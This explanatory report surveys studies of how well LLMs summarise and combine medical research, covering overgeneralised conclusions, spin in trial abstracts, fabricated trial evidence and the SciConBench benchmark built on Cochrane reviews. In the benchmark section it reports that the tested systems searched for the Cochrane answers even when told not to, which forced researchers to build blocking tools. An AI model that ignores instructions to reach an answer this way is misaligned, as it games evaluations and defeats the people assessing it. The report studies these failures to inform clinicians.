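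Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Every model they tested this way did worse except Claude. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this explanation. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, did help, with the odds of a generalised conclusion 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Most people can't use this remedy, because ordinary chatbot interfaces often don't offer the setting.

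Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts, using 100 full articles that the experts had already summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts'. The share of summaries with generalised conclusions differs by a smaller factor. If 30% of the experts' summaries had them, for example, the odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. The odds for the LLM summaries would then be 2.08, which is a share of 68%, or a little over twice as many.

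These results show a real difference in wording, but the percentages are weaker evidence of danger to patients. In one published example, DeepSeek kept the patients, the comparison and the outcomes of a study of weight-loss surgery, and mainly changed "was associated" to "is associated". Few doctors would treat a patient differently because of that. In a more worrying example, researchers had concluded that a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully, but DeepSeek called it "safe and effective". Peters and Chin-Yee counted both changes but did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions.

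A follow-up study also suggests that tense has a modest effect on readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek how widely various research conclusions applied. On a five-point scale, the average rating was about a third of a point lower for the past tense than for a generic. The study may also help explain why LLMs overgeneralise. When asked for the best way to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose simply stating that a treatment "is effective" in 52% of its answers, while only 6% of people did. Most people preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5's answers often described its chosen wording as clear and easy for non-experts to use. Peters and Chin-Yee had earlier suggested that companies may train this habit into their models, because the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones.

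### Findings that sound too certain

The part of a paper that an LLM receives can affect how certain its summary sounds. Authors tend to put qualifiers such as "may" and "in this sample" in the discussion section, so an LLM that gets only the abstract misses them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields an LLM interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. The study used one LLM and a small set of journals from one publisher, but the problem could affect any tool that cannot read paywalled text.

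LLMs can also misjudge what a lack of evidence means. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026) tested GPT-5 on questions that researchers had already answered in published reviews. One question was whether an operation that fixes the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 correctly noted that there were no randomised trials, but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". It also sometimes treated "no evidence of a benefit" as "no benefit", the mistake in the last row of the table of errors. The study tested question answering rather than summarising, but a summary with the same mistake could lead a doctor to rule out a treatment that nobody has tested properly.

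The headache specialists who compared human and AI summaries for Lozano and colleagues noticed that the LLM sometimes called its own output a review or systematic review. This label could also inflate certainty by making a few condensed abstracts look like a thorough search of the evidence. The specialists warned that an accurate summary can still mislead if it repeats doses that researchers tested but regulators never approved.

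### Unsupported claims in summaries for different readers

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, July 2026) tested whether LLMs stay within their source when they write for different audiences. Williams took 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, mostly in cancer and the rest in mental health and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial three times, once each for clinicians, patients and insurers, which gave 1,800 summaries. Williams told the models to use only the registry record and to acknowledge missing data rather than fill the gaps.

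One person compared 51 of the summaries with their records and scored each on six aspects of faithfulness, where 3 meant fully faithful, 2 a minor problem and 1 a clear violation. Unsupported claims had by far the worst average, at 1.55. The accuracy of numbers averaged 2.29, and selective reporting and the handling of statistics both averaged above 2.7.

The average score of 1.55 means that at least 45% of the summaries had a clear violation. If every summary had scored 1 or 2, 45% would have scored 1. For each summary that scored 3, one more must have scored 1 to keep the average at 1.55. By similar arithmetic, at least a third of the summaries had some problem with their numbers.

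These rates are high, but the source was a registry record, not the published paper. If an LLM explained how a drug works and the record did not, the explanation counted as unsupported even if it was standard pharmacology. Such additions broke the instructions, but many may have been true. The result also depends on one person's judgement of 51 summaries. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims than the others, perhaps because explaining a trial in plain language requires more paraphrasing and background.

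### Models that matched experts

Researchers in Johannesburg reported a much better result in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026). They chose 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The evidence conflicts, so the papers were a good test of judgement. Four models filled in a detailed questionnaire on each paper's methods, findings, limitations and strength of evidence. Three experts per paper also answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge.

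Experts often disagree about such papers, so the researchers did not treat any single answer as correct. They added each model's answers to those of the three experts and checked whether overall agreement fell. Adding GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano made no significant difference, so by this test each model's answers were like those of another expert. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered agreement, because both were too lenient. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but the two Gemini models rated it as meeting 8 and 10 of the ten criteria for showing that a virus causes cancer.

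The researchers also checked 75 written answers from each model for invented or distorted information. They found none from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 cases from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 from GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano once wrongly stated that a study lacked proper controls, which would lead a reader to distrust sound evidence. Each model made 64 to 68 omissions when measured against the combined answers of three experts, which is a high standard. Most were minor, but on questions about methods the models often did not comment on the number of participants.

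This is good evidence that strong models can extract information from a paper accurately when asked specific questions. It is weaker evidence that they match experts in general, because a test on 24 papers about one virus could miss a moderate difference.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies' error rates comes from what each team counted as an error. Suppose an LLM wrote of the invented trial, "The drug works by preventing blood clots and lowers the risk of a second heart attack." Williams would count this as an unsupported claim, because the abstract doesn't mention clots. Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as a generalised conclusion, because it is in the present tense and names no group of patients. The physicians working with Hake and colleagues would probably not record a serious inaccuracy, since the main finding is right.

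The choice of source text can also make summaries seem less accurate than they are, including those written by people. Tang and colleagues found a higher proportion of fabrication errors (28%) in the Cochrane reviewers' own conclusions than in the LLMs' summaries. But the experts checked only against the abstracts, and the full reviews may have supported some of the statements counted as fabricated.

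Raters also differ in strictness, even when they follow the same instructions. Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, had two specialists in evidence synthesis assess 45 ChatGPT summaries and 30 human ones of the same 15 papers. One specialist found no errors in 64% of the ChatGPT summaries and 83% of the human ones, while the other found none in 36% and 73%. Both found errors in a smaller share of the human summaries. The ChatGPT summaries also discussed the papers' quality and their place in the wider literature far more often, which created more chances for error.

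The task also matters, because a questionnaire prompts the LLM for the sample size and limitations, which it can skip in a free summary. The length of the text matters too. In the Johannesburg study, a human reader found 13 contradictions within the papers, such as figures that did not match. GPT-5 found only one of these when it had the full papers, but 12 when it had just the relevant passages. The researchers concluded that it could spot such problems but lost track of them in a long text. It also found five contradictions in the full papers that the human reader had missed.

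How LLM summaries compare with human ones depends on who wrote the human ones and how the summaries are scored. In *Large Language Model versus Clinician Written Summaries of Research Papers*, Guthmann, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Microsoft Copilot with POEMs, short research summaries that experts write for family doctors. They found errors in 2 of 24 Copilot summaries and 9 of 24 POEMs. Copilot also scored higher on a 13-item quality scale, partly because the POEMs often left out background and limitations. A summary can include everything on a checklist and still end with too broad a conclusion, so this doesn't contradict the result from Peters and Chin-Yee. ChatGPT-4 also did well against summaries written for the public. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* (2025), one rater gave the top accuracy score to 82% of ChatGPT-4's summaries and 71%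 of the original lay summaries, and a second rater also scored ChatGPT-4 higher.

Accuracy also varies between models, and newer ones are not always better. GPT-5 made none of the distortions that GPT-5 Nano did, as expected of the larger model. But ChatGPT-4o drew broader conclusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo from the same abstracts, while the conclusions in summaries by GPT-3.5, which is older than both, did not differ significantly in breadth from those in the originals.

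## When the paper itself misleads: exaggerated abstracts and unsound evidence

An LLM can summarize a paper without adding any errors and still mislead the reader. If researchers write in their abstract that a drug works when their data don't show it, an accurate summary will repeat the claim, and a doctor who checks the summary against the abstract won't find the error.

### What counts as spin

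Researchers' exaggeration of their own results is usually called spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, defines it as reporting that presents a new treatment as beneficial although the trial found no statistically significant difference in its primary outcome, or that distracts readers from that result. The definition applies whatever the motive, so spin can come from carelessness or hope as well as from an intent to deceive.

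The primary outcome is the one researchers choose in advance as the main test of the treatment. They choose it in advance because a trial that measures many outcomes will probably find a difference in one of them by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

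Suppose the researchers in the invented heart-attack trial had chosen deaths as their primary outcome. With 240 deaths in the drug group and 250 in the placebo group, the trial would have failed its main test. The authors could still write a positive abstract in several ways:

- They could lead with another outcome, as in "the drug cut second heart attacks by 25%", and leave deaths out of the conclusion.
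- They could pick out a group of patients who happened to do well, as in "the drug reduced deaths in women".
- They could describe the 10 fewer deaths as "an encouraging trend".
- They could present heart attacks as if they had been the primary outcome all along, which researchers call outcome switching.
- They could recommend the drug to everyone who has had a heart attack, including people the trial excluded.

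When a trial compares two active treatments, authors can also treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the two work equally well. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin. According to several of them, this was the most common form in trials with non-significant results. Spin can hide harms too. *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies* counts it as spin to claim that a treatment is safe when the trial was too small to show it.

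Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials published in December 2006 with non-significant primary results. They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles. Chiu and colleagues later collected five estimates of how often spin appears in the abstracts of such trials, which ranged from 40% to 68% with a median of 60.5%.

Newer figures are similar. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) from allergy and immunology trials with non-significant primary results. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) looked at recent trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, and found spin in 14 of the 22 with a non-significant primary result (64%) and 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). Spin is therefore less common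 across all trial abstracts than the 60% figure suggests. Identifying spin also takes judgement, which may explain part of the range.

### A trial of two breast cancer drugs

*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) compared the two drugs in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened despite earlier hormone treatment. Some received a monthly injection of fulvestrant and the others took a daily oral dose of anastrozole. The researchers wanted to show that fulvestrant was better, and the primary outcome was time until the cancer progressed.

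The reported hazard ratio was 0.92, meaning that among women whose cancer had not yet progressed, it progressed at a rate 8% lower with fulvestrant than with anastrozole. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher. The trial did not show that fulvestrant was better, but it did not rule out a useful benefit or a small disadvantage.

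The paper concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole" and that the results slightly favoured it. To support "at least as effective", researchers normally set a limit before the trial on how much worse a treatment can be and still count as acceptable. If the researchers had set that limit at a hazard ratio of 1.25, this trial would have met it, because the whole interval lies below 1.25, but it would have failed with a limit of 1.10. A limit chosen after the results are known proves little, since researchers can pick one that the trial meets.

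Other figures in the abstract also make fulvestrant look better than the main result does. The median time to progression was 5.4 months with fulvestrant and 3.4 months with anastrozole, but a median reflects only one point in the follow-up. The hazard ratio uses all of the follow-up and shows a much smaller and uncertain difference. Among women whose tumours responded, the response lasted a median of 19.0 months with fulvestrant and 10.8 months with anastrozole. But only 17.5% of the women responded, about 70 of the 400, and they were not selected at random.

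An LLM could summarise the abstract like this:

> In postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed on hormone treatment, fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole, with slightly better results overall. The median time to progression was 5.4 months with fulvestrant and 3.4 months with anastrozole.

The abstract supports every statement in this summary, but a doctor might take the summary to mean that fulvestrant delays progression by two months, and therefore choose monthly injections over a daily pill.

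The paper's claim that fulvestrant was no worse was probably correct. eviQ's *1305 Breast metastatic fulvestrant* reports that when researchers later combined this trial with a similar one, overall survival was 27.4 months with fulvestrant and 27.7 with anastrozole. The spin was in making a trial that had failed to show an advantage look as if it had shown a small one.

### How spin changes LLMs' ratings

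In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues measured how spin affects expert readers. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin and rewrote each one without it. 300 clinicians with research experience each read one abstract and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Those who read a version with spin rated the benefit 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). These readers also rated the trials as slightly less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed a problem.

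In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 LLMs the same 30 pairs of abstracts and asked them the same question. The abstracts called the treatments "treatment A" and "comparator B", so the models could not easily draw on what they had learned about particular drugs. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment by an average of 3.38 points. The table shows the increase for some of the models, both with a simple request and with an instruction to check for spin before rating the treatment.

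| Rater | Simple request | Check for spin first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B (trained on medical text) | 4.83 | 3.60 |
| Average of 22 LLMs | 3.38 | 1.14 |
| Human experts | 0.71 | not tested |

In response to a simple request, every model produced a larger increase than the experts did. The smallest increase, 1.24 points, was within the experts' confidence interval, but most were far above it. Extra training on medical text did not reliably help.

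Part of the difference may come from the rewritten abstracts. The version of the fulvestrant abstract printed by Yun and colleagues concludes that the drug "was not more effective", which is a little too firm for an interval that includes a 26% reduction. An LLM that takes both this conclusion and the original one literally would give very different ratings. But the experts read equally firm conclusions, and their ratings differed much less. The models also had to answer with a number and no explanation, and all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

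Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as having spin or not, though the average across models was only 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Yet Claude's benefit ratings rose by 2.50 points when an abstract contained spin. The ability to detect spin evidently had little effect on the rating unless the request told the model to use it.

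### Spin in plain-language summaries

Yun and colleagues also asked the models to explain each abstract in words a ten-year-old could understand. One pair of abstracts described a trial in children with leukaemia. When Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B explained the version with spin, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but also that girls did better than boys on the treatment and that using it was good for survival. When it explained the version without spin, it wrote that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

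Three LLMs then rated the benefit of the treatments from these plain-language summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. Spin had about as large an effect in the abstracts themselves, so the models passed it on but did not clearly add to it.

The experiment included no patients or other lay readers, so it cannot show how much the summaries would mislead people. But spin in news stories does affect lay readers. In Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, patients and caregivers who read stories about later-stage drug trials rated the benefit at 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without it.

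### Asking an LLM to look for spin

Asking the model to check for spin first reduced the average increase from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The request defined spin, asked whether the abstract contained any, and told the model to be more sceptical if it did. This worked better than correctly telling the model whether there was spin, which left an increase of 1.94 points. Anyone can add such a request to a chatbot prompt, but they have to know about spin to think of it. All 30 trials had non-significant primary results, so the experiment could not show whether the same request would make an LLM too sceptical of a treatment that works.

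The effects were weaker in a larger test. Yun and colleagues took 150 abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write versions without spin. Spin raised the LLMs' benefit ratings by 1.99 points for the abstracts and by 0.80 to 1.70 points for the plain-language summaries. Checking for spin first also helped less. Yun and colleagues think the effects were smaller because an LLM, not an expert, had rewritten the abstracts. If GPT-4o left some of the spin in, the two versions would differ less. No human experts rated these abstracts, so the LLMs' ratings can't be compared with theirs.

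Asking a model a factual question may work better than asking it about benefit. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcome. The best model, o1, was right for 97% of the trials when it had the title and full abstract, and for 92% when it had only the conclusion. It classified ten failed trials as successes from the conclusion but as failures from the full abstract. In six of these, the conclusion did not mention the primary outcome. In two others there was no spin, and the model had probably confused the new treatment with the comparison treatment.

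LLMs can also screen many abstracts at once. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) first tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 60 cancer abstracts from Boutron's experiment. The model flagged all of the abstracts with spin and 9% of those without. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals. If its error rates were the same there, about 39% of those abstracts would actually have spin, since 39% plus 9% of the remaining 61% is roughly 44.6%.

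Outcome switching is harder to detect because an abstract can look consistent even after researchers have changed the primary outcome. Catching it requires comparing the published outcome with the one in the trial's original plan, and the wording often differs even when the outcome is the same. For example, a plan might name HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, while the article reports "glycaemic control".

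Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small, freely available LLMs could match such descriptions. They combined the votes of three models and got 90% of 2,496 outcome pairs right. But a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 79%, because that share of the pairs did not match. The models found 79% of the true matches, and 76% of the pairs they called matches were correct. Older language models that other researchers had trained specifically for this task did better, though on a version of the data that contained duplicates.

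The LLMs could also explain their decisions, which would help a reader check them. More than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented material. Ajdovec and colleagues did the work in 2024 and 2025 with models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is weak evidence of what the best current LLMs can do. They also tested only one step in detecting one kind of spin.

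### When the evidence is false

A careful reader can often detect spin because the paper's conclusion does not fit its results. When the data are fabricated, the conclusion may fit the results, so an LLM would have to compare the paper with what it learned in training to question the data.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether LLMs do this. They took 203 treatment questions from Cochrane reviews, along with the trials that answered them, and had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment in each question and trial while leaving the rest unchanged. The replacements were made-up words such as "blirbex", unrelated medical treatments, everyday objects such as bowling balls, and dangerous substances such as mustard gas.

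Nine LLMs, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to classify an outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or as "uncertain". They were more likely to choose "uncertain" when they weren't given the trials. When they were given altered trials, in which the treatment had been replaced, they mostly answered as they had for the real treatment, even if the replacement was an object or a poison. In up to 80% of answers about dangerous substances, the models' written reasoning didn't indicate that anything was wrong. One model flagged a trial in which cocaine was part of an HIV treatment, but another interpreted a SIM card as possibly a flat, absorbable material.

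Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with this instruction, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Telling them to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference, and larger models were not consistently more cautious. The researchers also tried adding another LLM's warnings about implausible evidence, or having the model answer from its own knowledge before it received the trials. They tested these two remedies on two small models. Both remedies made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

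Mo and colleagues found a clue to the cause in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They tracked the model's internal numbers for the word "toaster" as it processed a trial of toasters as a treatment. After about six mentions, these numbers consistently resembled those for a medical treatment. The model seems to have started with the word's ordinary meaning and lost it as the false evidence built up, though this result covers only one word in one model.

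This is hard to fix without making LLMs less useful, because retrieval helps only if an LLM follows the papers it receives. A new trial can overturn an old belief, and an LLM that rejected every surprising result would miss such findings. "Blirbex" could be the name of a new drug, so answering from the trials is reasonable. Even a rule against poisons would sometimes fail, since arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia. Mo and colleagues do not propose how to balance fidelity to a source against safety. But an LLM can report a result accurately and also warn that it is implausible, which these models rarely did.

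Doctors would not prescribe an absurd treatment such as a bowling ball, and newer or larger models may be better at noticing false evidence for one. But false research in real journals is usually much less obvious. The retracted 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, for example, concerned a real drug and a real disease, so an LLM would have had far less reason to doubt it than a trial of mustard gas.

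## Combining many studies into one conclusion

A doctor who suspects spin or false data in one trial can compare it with other trials on the same question, because an exaggerated or invented result often doesn't match the rest. Systematic reviewers make this comparison, and a Cochrane review can take them more than two years. A chatbot attempts something similar in seconds when it answers a question from several papers.

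### Why combining is harder than condensing

When an LLM summarizes one paper, the right conclusion is usually somewhere in the text, but when it combines several, that conclusion may not appear in any of them. Suppose other researchers had run two more trials of the invented heart-attack drug. One tested it in 4,000 people over 75. The other compared 200 people who took it with 200 who got only usual care, so everyone knew who was taking the drug.

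| Trial | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, ages 55 to 75 | 150 of 5,000 | 200 of 5,000 | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) |
| People over 75 | 88 of 2,000 | 80 of 2,000 | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.48) |
| Small trial without a placebo | 6 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 0.40 (0.16 to 1.01) |

Two of the three trials suggest a benefit, but counting trials gives one with 400 people as much weight as one with 10,000. Reviewers usually give more precise trials more weight, calculated as one divided by the square of the trial's standard error. Here the original trial gets 65% of the weight, the trial in older people 32% and the small trial 3%. The combined relative risk is 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), a reduction of 17%.

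That calculation assumes that the drug works equally well in all three trials, which looks doubtful. Another standard method allows the true effect to vary between trials. It gives a similar relative risk, 0.81, but an interval of 0.55 to 1.19, which includes no effect. Reviewers might also exclude the small trial, because people who know they are taking a new drug may behave differently or get closer attention from their doctors. Without it, the first method gives 0.85 (0.72 to 1.01), an interval that also includes no effect, though only barely.

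The reviewers therefore have to decide which trials to trust and whether the patients are similar enough to combine the results. They might conclude that the drug may reduce second heart attacks in people under 75 and that its effect in older people is uncertain. Cochrane reviewers generally use "may" for low-certainty evidence and "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence. An LLM that wrote "the drug reduces heart attacks by 17%" would have the arithmetic right but lose both the doubt and the difference between age groups.

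### A test based on Cochrane reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs combine evidence. Its benchmark, SciConBench, pairs about 9,200 questions with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. An LLM wrote each question from the review's stated objective. One asks about the benefits and risks of medical treatments before surgery for women with uterine fibroids. The system being tested answers each question in a paragraph, usually after searching the web.

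To score a paragraph, the researchers split it into single facts, and did the same with the Cochrane reviewers' conclusion. "The drug may reduce heart attacks but increases serious bleeding", for example, would become two facts. An automated judge compared each fact in the paragraph with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, and labelled it supported, contradicted or neither. It also decided which facts from the reviewers' conclusion the paragraph covered. Three formulas turn these labels into scores between 0 and 1:

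- Precision = (supported facts ÷ all facts in the paragraph) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all facts in the paragraph)
- Recall = reference facts that the paragraph covers ÷ all reference facts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system therefore can't score well by writing one safe sentence, which would have high precision but low recall, or by listing everything it finds, which would have high recall but low precision.

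Suppose a paragraph contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 11 and contradicts 1. The paragraph also covers 5 of the 10 reference facts. Its precision is 11/20 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, its recall is 0.50, and its F1 is about 0.51. If the contradicted fact had been unsupported instead, F1 would have been 0.52. A contradiction therefore barely lowers F1, even if it reverses the review's main finding, so readers also need the contradiction rate.

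Cochrane's conclusions are online, so a system can find the answer without combining any studies. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung), the lead researcher reports that the systems searched for the Cochrane reviews even when told not to. The team therefore built search tools that block the review and other pages that reveal its conclusion. For five of the six systems whose searches the team logged, the filter caught between 50% and 82% of Google searches.

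The open setting is closer to ordinary use, because a doctor would want a tool to find the Cochrane review. The blocked setting is closer to a doctor asking about a treatment that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Scores with and without the review

The main test used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The table shows the F1 scores of six systems. The last two are OpenAI "deep research" systems, which run many searches and read web pages before they write.

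| System | No web search | Search, review accessible | Search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system scored lower when the review was blocked, and the best score was then 0.337. Web search raised Claude's score by 0.091 when it could find the review, but by almost nothing when it could not. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in four models with downloadable weights, which all scored within 0.022 of their no-search scores when the review was blocked. Much of the benefit of search seems to have come from finding a conclusion that human reviewers had already written.

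The scoring may exaggerate this a little. With the review blocked, search raised Claude's recall from 0.270 to 0.329, so reading other sources helped it cover more of the reviewers' conclusion. But its precision fell from 0.464 to 0.350, largely because it added details that were not in the review's abstract, and some of those details were probably true.

Almost every system also did worse on reviews of treatments than on other kinds, such as reviews of how a disease is likely to progress. The researchers think treatment reviews are harder because they require combining effect sizes from several randomised trials. The area of medicine usually made little difference.

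Newer models have improved, though unevenly. In September 2026, the team tested seven recent models in the blocked setting on 185 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well above the earlier best, but the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The main test used a different set of reviews, so the comparison with earlier scores is approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol is not OpenAI's flagship, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The SciConBench website adds the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories every month.

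The team also put the original 268 questions to three tools that doctors and the public already use, without blocking the reviews. AI Overview is the answer that appears above Google's search results, and AI Mode is Google's chatbot-style search.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
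| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did best, performing about as well as o3-deep-research did when it had access to the review. But it covered only about half of the reference facts, and half of its conclusions contradicted the review at least once. Each question included a request to use the best and most recent evidence and to discuss its uncertainty and contradictions. Few patients would add that to a Google search, so the answers they get may be less careful.

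Jung argues that since the reviews were available online, these tools probably failed at combining the evidence rather than at finding it. That inference is weaker for the public tools than for the systems whose searches the team could log, because a public tool may not have retrieved a review that was online, or may have received only part of it.

### Why a few wrong facts affect so many conclusions

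Half of OpenEvidence's conclusions contained errors, even though only 3.0% of its facts contradicted the reviews. Each conclusion contains many facts, and it was counted as containing an error if even one was wrong.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could access the reviews, its conclusions contained 34.5 facts on average, and 3.6% of those facts contradicted the reviews. If each fact independently had a 3.6% chance of contradicting the reviews, a conclusion of that length would have a 72% chance of containing at least one contradicted fact (1 − 0.964^34.5).

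In practice, 60.8% of the conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact. This is lower than would be expected if errors were independent, mainly because they tended to occur together. On average, there were 34.5 × 0.036 = 1.24 contradicted facts per conclusion. Since 39.2% of the conclusions had none, the rest had about two each. A doctor who finds one contradiction in a conclusion therefore has good reason to look for another.

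This arithmetic also makes long answers look worse. GPT-5.1 wrote about 54 facts per conclusion with the reviews accessible, and 84.0% of its conclusions contained a contradiction. DR Tulu, a small open system, had the lowest rate in the blocked setting, at 44.8%. But it wrote only about 16 facts per conclusion, a larger share of them contradicted the reviews (5.3%), and its F1 was the lowest of any system, at 0.145. The share of conclusions with an error is therefore a poor way to rank tools, though it does show how often an answer will need correcting.

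### Reversed effects and overstated certainty

The researchers themselves read 30 of the conclusions to see what kinds of mistakes the systems made. The most worrying kind reversed the direction of an effect. One question was about people with bleeding in the brain not caused by injury. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that, compared with standard medical treatment, surgery to remove the clot may improve patients' chances of functioning well afterwards and may reduce deaths. But o3-deep-research, which could have found the review, wrote that large trials and combined analyses had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery.

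The two trials the answer named, STICH and STICH II, tested early open surgery and did not show a significant benefit. The review covered a wider range of operations to remove the clot and reached a more hopeful conclusion. So the answer was accurate about two well-known trials but gave the wrong impression of the evidence as a whole. A doctor who looked up those trials would find that they matched the answer, and might not discover what the review had concluded.

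Another answer overstated the certainty of evidence on the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the diet to be much better than usual eating habits at reducing both cardiovascular disease and its risk factors. The Cochrane reviewers had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with low to very low certainty. The trials were small and short, and many were at high risk of bias. The model grouped the disease with its risk factors and may have applied to both a confidence that only the evidence on risk factors, such as blood pressure, could support.

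The systems also made the opposite mistake and described moderate- or high-certainty evidence as weak. That could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that works.

A third kind of answer was too general. Cochrane reviewers found that programmes combining several behaviour changes may slightly improve quality of life for children under ten with obesity. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro, which was blocked from accessing the review, wrote that such programmes "consistently improve" activity levels, eating habits and knowledge about obesity. This makes the programmes sound more reliable than the reviewers found, and it omits quality of life.

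The team then examined 20 randomly chosen logs, which record what a system searched for and read before it wrote. The systems made mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 of the logs, and in retrieving or choosing sources in 6. Some systems turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that were in none of their sources. Twenty logs are too few to estimate reliably how often these errors occur.

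### How to read the scores

Many facts lower a system's F1 score because the review's abstract does not mention them, and these unsupported claims may well be true. For OpenEvidence, 37.2% of facts were unsupported in this way. An F1 of 0.34 therefore does not mean that a system is right a third of the time.

The label "contradicted" covers claims that go beyond the review as well as those that conflict with it. An answer could therefore count as a contradiction if it said "the drug reduces heart attacks" where the reviewers had written "may reduce". The 50.8% for OpenEvidence includes such lost caveats along with any reversed findings. Lost caveats can do harm, but a doctor would usually be more worried by a reversal.

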